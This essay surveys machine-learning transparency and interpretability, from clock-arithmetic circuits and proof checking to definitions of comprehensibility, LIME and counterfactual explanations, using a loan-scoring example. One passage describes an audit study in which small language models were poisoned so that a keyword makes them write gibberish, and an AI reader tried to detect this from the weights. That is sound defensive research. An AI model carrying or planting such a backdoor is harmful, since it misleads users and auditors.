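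Anyone with the file of weights had access to all of this as soon as training ended. Finding it took a suspicion that the numbers might repeat in cycles, a mathematical tool that splits a pattern into waves (the Fourier transform), and a series of experiments on the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies networks that multiply on the same kind of clock, shows how much can depend on choosing the right tool. Earlier researchers had full access to the weights, but the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, so they concluded that the method was different from the one for addition and less interpretable. So many frequencies appeared because the researchers used a version of the Fourier transform that suits addition. With the version that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition by taking a kind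 of logarithm.

An explanation of one network does not necessarily apply to another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that this use of Fourier transforms is specific to this kind of addition, although *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a model that generates images. Networks can also learn different mechanisms for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that networks can learn to add by another method, nicknamed "pizza", or run several methods in parallel. Researchers also found that changing the training settings could lead a network to learn a different mechanism, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore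 need a new explanation each time.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still described it as challenging to fully comprehend how large language models do even clock addition. Since then, researchers have built tools that find millions of features inside a single model, and Nguyen lists practical uses for knowledge of a model's mechanisms, such as updating a stored fact or diagnosing why the model makes things up. But nobody has an account of a whole large model comparable to the one for the clock. Goworek and colleagues remark that the tools now produce far more than anyone can read. One Anthropic tool generates more text about a model's inner workings than the model itself writes.

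### A chip that engineers already understand

Researchers studying a trained network can't easily tell whether they have missed something, because nobody has the right answer to compare theirs with. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by choosing a system that engineers understand thoroughly, the MOS 6502 chip used in early Apple and Atari computers. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its wiring from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of its roughly 3,500 transistors and record whatever they liked while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

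One experiment disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a small part of the brain. Many of the removals made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only one game do small jobs, such as part of an addition, that the game happens to depend on at that moment. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip contains a Donkey Kong transistor. Other methods also found real patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip is organised.

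Jonas and Kording's study shows that people can have complete data about a system's parts and still seriously misunderstand the whole. It tested only the methods of their own field, so it does not show that outsiders could never work out the chip. The engineers know what the data leave out, namely that groups of transistors form logic gates, that gates form adders and registers, and that these carry out instructions. The makers of a designed system could therefore disclose something more helpful by publishing the plans as well as the wiring. The makers of a trained network can describe its architecture and how they trained it, but they have no plans for what it learned.

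### Proofs that nobody can survey

Even a mathematical proof, which sets out what follows from what, can be disclosed without being understood. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match, and part of their proof was a computer's check of well over a thousand cases. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that mathematicians had until then expected to be able to survey a proof, meaning to look it over and take it in, which nobody could do with this one. He compared relying on the computer to an imaginary community whose members accept a theorem because a brilliant colleague, Simon, says it is true.

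Proof checkers have since dealt with part of this worry. A checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), about 45 percent of them came with checkable proof code. Anyone can inspect any line of this code. If the checker accepts the proof, mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but they may still have no idea why.

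Short proofs leave a smaller gap between disclosure and understanding. If an AI model's proof is only a few pages long, a specialist can study it in the ordinary way, whether or not a checker has accepted a formal version. A specialist can't do this with a very long formal proof unless somebody finds a shorter argument inside it.

Mathematicians distinguish between checking a proof and understanding it. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston (1994) thought that the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof, not just know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was correct.

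Even the author of a proof can fail to understand why it works. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, challenged others to formalise a difficult theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Half a year later, he wrote that he had not understood why the argument worked when he issued the challenge. During the formalisation he realised that the argument's central move was to turn a problem about real numbers into a better-behaved problem about whole numbers. He had already written out every step himself before then. The formalisation helped him understand because people took the argument apart and rebuilt it. Someone who only downloaded the finished code would not get the same benefit.

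### When more disclosure conceals more

Disclosure can also make relevant material harder to find. Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016), in *Managing Opacity*, call information visible if it is recorded, approved for release and accessible to outsiders. They reserve "transparency" for the thick sense, in which outsiders can follow how an organisation reached its decisions. More visibility usually helps at first, but they propose that beyond some point it makes decisions harder to follow. Their proposal, like Heald's graph of nominal and effective transparency, is a hypothesis that is not based on measurements.

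Stohl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information flood, both of which Heald also describes. They call it *inadvertent opacity* when important items get lost by accident and *strategic opacity* when an organisation buries them on purpose. Their article gives the example of the London School of Economics library, whose catalogue in the early 1970s listed books only in the order in which they had arrived. Nothing was secret, but a reader who wanted a particular book might have had to go through the whole list.

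*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, includes this kind of concealment among ten limitations of transparency. In their example, an organisation that has to share its records prints them all out, leaving investigators to search hundreds of reams of paper for anything incriminating. Another limitation is that transparency can favour seeing over understanding. People learn about a complex system by interacting with it and changing it, which they can't do just by looking inside.

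Too much detail can keep readers from understanding, even when all of it is relevant. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers draw a map of an empire at full scale, and later generations find it useless. A map helps people because it leaves things out, and Demichelis concludes that an explanation of an AI model must likewise contain less information than the model. He quotes Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed a widely used explanation method and thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to comprehend a prediction to which thousands of features contribute, even if people can inspect each weight.

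These points add to premise 3. A person can have all the information and still lack understanding, in some cases partly because she has all of it.

### Objections

Defenders of transparency might say that the readers in these examples lacked only time or ability. The weights and the input together determine everything a network does, so a reader with unlimited time and perfect reasoning could work out every dependence and would understand the network from the disclosure alone.

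This is probably true, and it matters because a complete disclosure contains everything such a reader would need, whereas reasoning cannot recover what a false or partial one leaves out. But people who ask for transparency want it for actual applicants, journalists and regulators, and premise 3 is about them. More time would not always be enough either. The researchers who studied multiplication on the clock could have spent another year on the wrong kind of Fourier transform. They needed a different idea, which the weights did not supply. Nguyen also raises the possibility that some networks have no succinct description that a human could follow. An ideal reader might then understand such a network but be unable to explain it to anyone else.

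A more realistic objection replaces the ideal reader with a group. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, in thousands of pages. Perhaps none of them understood all of it in detail, but it seems wrong to say that nobody understood it at all. They could answer each other's questions, and together they could have passed tests that each would have failed alone. Research on the clock network followed a similar course, with successive teams extending or correcting the account. Disclosure was essential because it let later teams build on the methods and results that earlier ones had published.

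A group like this still has to exist. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that algorithms cannot be accountable without a critical audience. Specialists studied the clock network because it helped to answer a scientific question. They have no such reason to study a regional lender's scoring model, and publishing the model does not fund anyone to analyze it. Even if a consumer group analyzed it, the applicant would have only the group's report, and how much she understood would depend on how well the report was written.

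AI models could now provide the missing readers. They do not get bored, and one copy could examine a regional lender's model while another examined a national bank's. The Breakout results show that this is possible for simple, sparse networks. To see how far it extends, Goworek and colleagues tried something closer to an audit. They trained pairs of small language models and poisoned one model in each pair so that a certain keyword would make it write gibberish. Astra received the weights as plain text and could not run code.

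Astra picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the researchers had mixed the poison in throughout training. It succeeded in 7 of 10 when they had added the poison only at the end, which is not clearly better than guessing. It never identified the keyword or described the gibberish. In a harder test, add-on weights gave a model either a harmless or a malicious personality. Astra chose the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases, again without working out what it did. An auditor with these results would know that something was wrong with a model but not what to look for.

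Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 5.5 and small networks that classify images. The model did local arithmetic well. For instance, it correctly inferred from a few statistics in one file that training had stopped after about three updates. It was much worse at saying what a network was for, and mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57 percent accuracy for one that recognised animals. When Ahmed reordered the categories of a network trained on a famous set of pictures of animals and vehicles, the model still found two groups among the outputs. However, it misidentified every pair of categories it interpreted, apparently because it relied on its memory of the usual order.

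Both studies are small, most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and both withheld tools that an auditor would normally use. Goworek and colleagues also report that models from late 2025 could barely read weights, so the limits they found may not last. But even if an AI reader came to understand a lender's network completely, the applicant would learn about her refusal from the AI reader's account. That may be the best outcome available to her, but the argument's conclusion would still hold, because her understanding would come from an explanation that somebody or something produced from the disclosure.

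Advocates of openness can also reply that they never claimed disclosure was enough. They saw it as a necessary first step, and everyone knew that people would have to read, discuss and investigate afterwards. They can therefore accept every premise of the argument and its conclusion. This position is sensible, but it gives up the promise that made transparency attractive, which was that looking would lead to understanding and control more or less by itself. Its defenders also need to say who will do the work that follows disclosure, with what training and at whose expense. A law that only orders a lender to publish its model makes no provision for that work.

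### Whether disclosure is even necessary

The reply's assumption that understanding cannot begin without disclosure is also doubtful. In the seventeenth century, long before anyone could observe a molecule, Robert Boyle found by experimenting on trapped air that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks. Much of science works this way, because scientists have no description of nature's inner workings to start from.

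An outsider could treat the lender's scorecard the same way. Suppose the card is secret but the lender reports a score for every application. Someone who guesses that the score is a weighted sum of three figures needs only four invented applications to recover the whole card. One sets a baseline, and each of the others changes a single figure, so the difference in score shows what one percent of debt, one late payment or one year of history is worth. This outsider would then understand the card as well as the lender does. With a network that combines hundreds of inputs in irregular ways, the same approach would give useful hints about particular applicants, but four applications would be far too few.

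In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that transparency is "necessary but insufficient" for comprehensibility. To show why it is insufficient, they use the example of a large decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a branching series of simple questions. Every question is open to inspection, but a tree with thousands of branches is too big for anyone to take in. An algorithm can solve this problem by comparing two neighbouring endpoints and reporting the one answer that would have changed a person's result from refusal to acceptance.

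But Sokol and Vogt also observe that a separate program can generate such statements without reading a model's internals, by changing the inputs and checking the outputs. A program could try the applicant's file with debt payments of 44 percent, then 43, and so on, until the lender's system accepted her at 40. The resulting statement would be true, and she could act on it without having seen the scorecard. However, it would hold only for her, and only while her other figures stayed the same. Sokol and Vogt's claim of necessity is therefore best read as a claim about understanding how a model works, in its parts or as a whole, because a person can understand a good deal about one decision without that knowledge.

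*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) makes a stronger attack on disclosure. It argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. The paper proposes that an organisation commit to its decision rule in advance with a cryptographic technique that works like a sealed envelope. The organisation can later use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender could then prove that it fixed the rule before it saw the applicant's file, applied that rule to her file, and used the same rule for everyone, while keeping the rule secret.

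The proof would protect the applicant against a lender that makes up its rules as it goes along, but it would not help her understand her refusal, because it would not show her what the rule is or what would have changed the result. Kroll and colleagues therefore show that people can hold a lender to its rules without disclosure, but their proposal does not explain how anyone would come to understand those rules.

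Access to a model's internals remains important when different mechanisms produce the same results. A network that adds by the clock method and one that adds by the pizza method can give the same answer to every sum, so someone who sees only the questions and answers cannot tell them apart. Two scoring programs could likewise agree on every past applicant, even if one relies on income and the other on a postcode that correlates with income. They may then disagree on a new kind of applicant. Outsiders could discover the difference by testing invented applications, but they would have to think of the right ones first. Someone with the weights and the skill to analyse them has another way to find it.

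## Interpretability, intelligibility and comprehensibility

How much people understand of a published system depends on the system as well as on them. Researchers use three terms for how understandable a system is, each of which has competing definitions. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can work out from the system itself how it reaches its outputs. *Intelligibility* means the qualities of a theory or model that let a given group of users reason with it. *Comprehensibility* is the degree to which people can understand and use a system's stated rules or outputs, as measured by what they can then do.

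### Interpretability

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a common machine learning definition of interpretability: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This is broad enough to cover a lender that keeps its program secret but sends applicants a clear letter. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) adds that such definitions leave open what "understandable" means.

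Narrower definitions require access to the mechanism. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) defines a system as interpretable if a user can see, study and understand the mathematics that turns its inputs into outputs. Its examples include regression models, whose weights show how much each factor counts. Doran et al. doubt that most users could interpret a deep neural network. Interpretability in this sense requires both disclosure and a way for the user to work out the system's behaviour from its parts. The loan applicant can do this with the scorecard, but not with ten million weights.

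*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form, whatever the values of its weights, and treats openness as separate. The Breakout experiments raise a difficulty for this view. The network that GPT-6 Astra wrote by hand had the same basic design as the trained networks, yet AI readers could translate the written one completely and the trained ones only in part. A defender could answer that a network with 815 nonzero weights has a simpler form because anyone can delete the zeros, but that would mean the values of the weights affect the form.

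*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) writes the problem as a formula. Engineers normally choose a model's weights θ to make its errors as small as possible. To get an interpretable model, they would add a condition:

minimise L(f(z; θ), y) over θ, such that f is "interpretable" for h

Here f is the model, z its input, y the correct answer, L the size of the error and h the person who has to interpret the model. A computer can calculate everything except the condition, so engineers use a countable substitute, such as a limit on the number of rules. It is still an open question what the exact condition should be, and the paper proposes its own answer.

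In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that people interpret explanations, not systems, by producing another explanation that is easier to understand. They hold that every neural network already has an explanation. On a classic account by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, we explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the facts of the case. The lender's network serves as the law, the applicant's file supplies the facts, and her refusal follows by arithmetic. Another million multiplications would make the deduction longer, but it would still be valid. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

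A *local* interpretation covers only part of what the original explanation covers. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. For positive numbers, "it returns the number unchanged" is a correct and much simpler account. The lender's 40 percent rule is also local. It is exact for applicants with one late payment and five-year-old accounts, and only approximate for everyone else. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* is stricter and counts only translations that preserve the validity of the original, which would exclude the approximation.

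This account explains well what researchers do when they simplify a model. However, a printout of every multiplication would also count as an explanation of the refusal, although nobody could follow it. Erasmus and colleagues accept this because they think people can explain things they do not understand. The applicant needs an explanation she can follow, so this sense of "explanation" is too weak for her.

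### Intelligibility

Henk de Regt developed his account of intelligibility for scientific theories. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines intelligibility as the value scientists attribute to the qualities that make a theory easier to use, which may include simplicity, familiarity or the fact that the theory can be pictured. He also offers a test, which goes back to *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003). A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculations.

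The theory that a gas consists of tiny moving molecules passes this test. If someone heats a sealed tank, the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A physicist can predict this before writing down any equation. A clerk with a calculator might work through every step of a model, and so meet Lipton's standard of simulatability, without being able to foresee anything in this way.

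Intelligibility depends on the user's skills. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger was put off by the algebra of Werner Heisenberg's quantum theory, which he found impossible to visualise, but physicists fluent in the algebra used it productively. Likewise, a loan officer may reason easily with a scoring formula that means nothing to an applicant.

De Regt's test gives a sufficient condition for intelligibility, so a theory that fails it might be intelligible in some other way. An intelligible theory can also be wrong. For understanding, de Regt requires an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that made-up stories seem able to meet these requirements. Suppose the applicant wrongly believes the lender dislikes people who rent. Her theory is easy to reason with and may fit the few refusals she has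 heard about, but it would mislead her about what to change.

Rich Caruana and colleagues applied the word "intelligible" to machine learning in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, Caruana had worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. When it compared a patient who had died with one who had survived, it rated the patient who died as higher risk 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression.

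Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A system that used the pattern to send such patients home would have deprived them of that care. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others like it that nobody would notice, so the team chose logistic regression instead.

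The 2015 paper offered a model that was both accurate and readable:

log-odds of death = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + terms for selected pairs of features

The log-odds are the probability of death rescaled so that separate contributions can be added. Each *f* is a curve or a set of bars that a doctor can look at. This model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but doctors could see that the asthma term was below zero. They could delete or redraw it without changing the rest of the model.

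The readable form exposed the pattern, but a reader without medical knowledge could have looked at the same bar and accepted it without seeing the danger. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) separates comprehensibility from *plausibility*, which is roughly how willing people are to accept a rule as an explanation. "Asthma lowers risk" is easy to comprehend, but it alarmed the doctors because they found it implausible.

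### Comprehensibility

Comprehensibility has been a goal of machine learning for decades. In 1983 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed that a program that learns from examples should express its results as symbolic descriptions, similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might give of the same cases. Each component should be a single chunk of information, "directly interpretable in natural language". "More than two late payments" meets this requirement, unlike a weighted sum of 300 inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) quotes Michalski's postulate in full. He did not say how to measure progress towards this goal.

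Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, turned the goal into three criteria in 1988. A learning program meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols. It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. A lender's neural network would meet only the weak criterion. A program that worked out the scorecard from past decisions and printed it would meet the strong one. It would meet the ultra-strong one if people who read the printout judged new applications better than people who had only studied the past decisions.

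Nobody had tested a program against the ultra-strong criterion before Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, because researchers had no working definition of comprehension. The team modelled theirs on the reading tests that schoolchildren take. The comprehensibility of a program *P* for a population *S*, written *C*(*S*, *P*), is the average accuracy with which people from *S* classify new, randomly chosen cases after studying *P* briefly and without looking at it again. Let *E* be a set of examples and *M*(*E*) the program that a machine has learned from them. The machine meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion if

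*C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)) > *C*(*S*, *E*)

The test is whether people do better after studying the program than after studying the examples. Muggleton and colleagues found a program that passed it with human participants.

The comparison matters because a single accuracy figure can make a program seem more comprehensible than it is. Suppose twenty people read the scorecard and each judges ten new applications. If they get 180 of the 200 right, the scorecard's comprehensibility is 0.9. But if the lender accepts 80 percent of applicants, anyone who always answered "accept" would score about 0.8 without reading the scorecard.

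Comprehensibility therefore requires both disclosure and a measured effect on particular readers. The measure covers only prediction, one of the four tests of understanding. It also penalises anything too long to remember, even if people could use it well with the page in front of them.

### Disagreements over the words

The computer scientist Yves Kodratoff called interpretability ill defined in 1994. The 2026 review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* still finds no clear consensus on how interpretability differs from explainability.

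Doran and colleagues use "comprehensible" differently from Muggleton's team, even though Tarek Besold co-wrote both papers. They call a system comprehensible if, along with its output, it produces words, images or other symbols that help the user relate the output to the input. Such a system can be completely opaque inside. They compare it to a doctor who tells a patient what the tests indicated without explaining how the tests work. When the same doctor takes a colleague through the technical reasoning, she is more like an interpretable system. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes an opaque system of this sort as a possible "communicating black box".

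Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider *understandability* the most essential concept and use "intelligibility" as a synonym. A model is understandable if people can understand what it does without an explanation of its internal structure. Because people differ, understandability depends on the audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticise researchers who use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and describe interpretability as a passive feature of a model. Yet their own definition of interpretability includes the ability to explain.

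Markus and colleagues see no practical need for so many terms. They include comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability under interpretability, which requires an explanation to be clear and compact. They define explainability as interpretability plus *fidelity*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually does. They reject Doran's distinction on the grounds that hidden workings matter only because they limit how accurate an explanation can be, which fidelity already covers. However, a compact explanation may still be useless to a reader who does not know its vocabulary.

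Other authors define these terms differently. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, adopt a scheme by Combi and colleagues in which a system is more interpretable the more easily users can sense what led to a decision, and more understandable the better they can tell how it works. Definitions of *explicability* also vary. Gesina Schwalbe and Bettina Finzel, in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), use it to mean making a model's properties open to inspection, which is close to disclosure. Luciano Floridi and colleagues, in an influential 2018 framework for AI ethics, used it to mean intelligibility combined with accountability, so that people know both how a system works and who is responsible for it.

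Official bodies have added their own definitions. The table quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary standard from two international standards organisations.

| Document | Term | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Interpretability | "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes" |
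| NIST framework | Explainability | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Explainability | the property of expressing "important factors influencing the AI system results in a way that humans can understand" |

NIST uses "explainability" to refer to how a system works, whereas Doran's team uses "interpretability" for this. If a contract required the lender's system to be "interpretable", the lender could satisfy NIST's definition by telling the applicant what a score of 20 means for her application. Under Doran's definition, the lender would have to show her the calculation.

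Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts out some of this by asking who is doing what. Interpreting is making sense of something, and explaining is giving an account to someone else. The lender's analyst interprets the network and then explains the refusal to the applicant, who has to interpret the explanation. She may take it differently from how the analyst meant it, so finding out whether she understands requires observation.

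### The terms applied to five systems

The scorecard is a five-line rule that does well on all three counts if the lender publishes it. But suppose the card and every applicant's file said "code K7" instead of "late payment". People could still classify new files correctly, so comprehensibility in Muggleton's sense might stay high, but the applicant could no longer use the card to plan because she would not know what to do about her K7s.

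In a balanced decision tree with 10,000 branches, each ending in a decision, about 14 yes-or-no questions lead to any one decision. The applicant could follow her own path in a minute, so she could interpret her own refusal. Nobody could remember the whole tree after a brief study, so its comprehensibility would be low. Her path might also look arbitrary, since it would not include the reasons for the questions. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, describe the same problem in early expert systems, which listed the rules behind a decision but gave no information about their general goals or strategy. They also warn that a system is not explainable just because it consists of symbols.

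Calculating one score by hand from a linear formula with 2,000 factors would take 2,000 multiplications. However, each factor has the same effect for everybody, so a reader who looks up the weight for late payments knows what one fewer would do to the score. The tree may not allow such a general statement, because a higher income could help on one branch and hurt on another. The formula is partly intelligible by de Regt's test, because users can see which way a change will push the score but cannot guess whether an applicant will pass.

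A network with published weights is completely disclosed but may still be hard to interpret, understand or comprehend. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses the term "inference opacity" for cases in which experts who inspect a model cannot say why it gives a particular output for a particular input. A network can become easier to interpret without changing. The network that adds on a clock face had the same weights before and after Nanda and colleagues worked out its method, but other researchers could interpret it far more easily afterwards. Interpretability thus depends on people's tools and ideas as well as on the model's form.

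Outsiders cannot interpret a secret system, but it can still be comprehensible in Doran's sense if it gives reasons. Suppose the lender's secret program scores applicants by postcode, while its refusal letters give debt as the reason. If people in the low-scoring postcodes also tend to have high debts, readers of the letters could predict most decisions correctly. The applicant would discover that the reason was false only if she paid off her debts and the lender refused her again. People can therefore predict a system's decisions well from a false account of it, unless the test includes cases where debts and postcodes would lead to different decisions.

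### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention. She argues that the word and related terms lack a precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as having few nonzero weights, captures it.

It is also unclear what people are supposed to understand. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, lists the prediction itself, the inner workings that produced it and the justification for it. Krishnan stresses that a cause is different from a justification. If someone asks a person why she gave an answer, describing her firing neurons doesn't help. Similarly, a trace of the lender's network could show how the refusal came about without showing whether it was reasonable.

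Krishnan also objects that interpretability is often only a means to an end, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that people who treat the lack of it as the problem overlook other ways to achieve that end. A regulator who suspects that a lender's model discriminates by age could compare its decisions on older and younger applicants with similar finances, without interpreting the model. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues similarly that trust does not require interpretability. Heart patients, for example, check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to rely on the device. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it may keep models from working reliably on new patients or keep doctors from making good decisions with them.

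Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other solutions compelling, but reply that this is no reason to stop defining interpretability, especially when researchers confuse it with other concepts. Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning it. Her charge of vagueness is justified for Doshi-Velez and Kim's broad definition, and the official definitions have made the confusion worse. The charge does not apply to Muggleton's definition of comprehensibility, which gives a number for a given program and population, though it is precise partly because it measures so little.

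The pneumonia case is a better reply to her claim about means and ends. Testing the neural network on other past patients' records would not have revealed the danger, because those with asthma had also received intensive care and the network's low risk estimates for them would have looked accurate. Doctors could have compared its estimates for the same patient with and without asthma, but only if they had already thought of asthma. A readable model revealed the problem without their having to look for it. Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models from the start.

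Krishnan can correctly answer that interpretability was still only a means to safe treatment in this case, but other means are not always available. The loan applicant mostly wants to know what to change, and a program could find that out by testing variations of her file, without anyone interpreting the lender's model. A regulator looking for mistakes nobody has thought of would find interpretability much harder to replace.

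## Explainability and explanations of closed systems

A lender can keep its scoring program secret and still tell an applicant why it refused the loan. A system has *explainability* if its audience can get an account of its outputs that they can follow. Explainability differs from interpretability, intelligibility and comprehensibility in that the audience does not need to see the system or its rules, and the account may be a single sentence about one case. The system itself may be a trade secret or a published network that nobody can understand.

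Most explanations of closed systems are *post-hoc*, meaning they are produced after the output, usually with the help of a second, simpler model. They concern what Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a model's behaviour (its outputs) rather than its functionality (the calculations inside it). He notes that naming one input that critically influenced the output can be enough.

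Suppose a second lender scores people with this formula, which it keeps secret:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

Income is measured in tens of thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 5. A man who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses him. Because the formula is so short, we can check each explanation against it, though nobody would need a second model to explain it.

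### A simple formula fitted around one case

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complicated one for cases close to the one in question. The best-known way to build one is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model that will answer queries. For the refused man it would go roughly like this:

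1. Take his file, which shows an income of 4 and two missed payments.
2. Invent many similar files by changing his figures, for example to an income of 5, or to three missed payments.
3. Run each invented file through the lender's program and record the score. The two examples get 4 and −1.
4. Give each file a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real one.
5. Fit a simple formula to the weighted scores and report the factors that count most in it.

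In symbols, the explanation of a file *x* is the formula *g*, out of a set of simple formulas, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's program, and Ω(g) measures how complicated *g* is, for instance by the number of factors in it. L measures how badly *g* imitates the program near *x*:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the invented files *z*, and πₓ(z) is the weight from step 4. For text and images, *g* takes a simplified version of *z* as its input, such as a list of the words present.

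The lender's formula is linear, so the surrogate recovers it exactly, adding two points for each 10,000 of income and subtracting three for each missed payment. Real models are rarely this simple. Suppose the lender subtracts three points for each of the first two missed payments but nine for the third. On his present income, the man would score 5 with one missed payment, 2 with two and −7 with three. The straight line that best fits these scores falls by six points per missed payment. With two missed payments, this figure overstates the three points he would gain from having one fewer and understates the nine he would lose from having one more.

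The surrogate still makes the same decisions as the lender. If the three files count equally, it scores them 6, 0 and −6, so it approves the first and refuses the others. The error shows only if the man's income changes too. If he had an income of 35,000 and one missed payment, the surrogate would give him 5 points and approve him, but the lender would give him 4 and refuse him.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the invented files and telling the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the explanation also depends on which files LIME samples, which adds uncertainty, and that the size of the neighbourhood is a compromise. According to Mittelstadt, anyone who builds a local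 approximation has to trade off how much insight it gives, how simple it is and how many cases it covers.

Surrogates have nevertheless exposed bad models. One program that Ribeiro and colleagues examined classified messages from online discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism, and was right on 94 percent of the messages not used to train it. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those came from the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, and the program would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

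### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the facts would have had to differ for a decision to be different. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have been offered it on £45,000. They define such an explanation as a statement that a person got a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and would have got another score if those values had been different and everything else the same. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would alter the result.

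To find it, a computer looks for an altered file *x′* that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where *x* is the real file, f the lender's program and *y′* the desired score, here 5. The first term penalises altered files that miss the desired score, and the second, d, penalises distance from the real file. The computer finds the best *x′*, increases λ so that missing the target costs more, and repeats this until the score is close enough. This is much like training a neural network, except that the computer adjusts the file and leaves the weights alone.

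For distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

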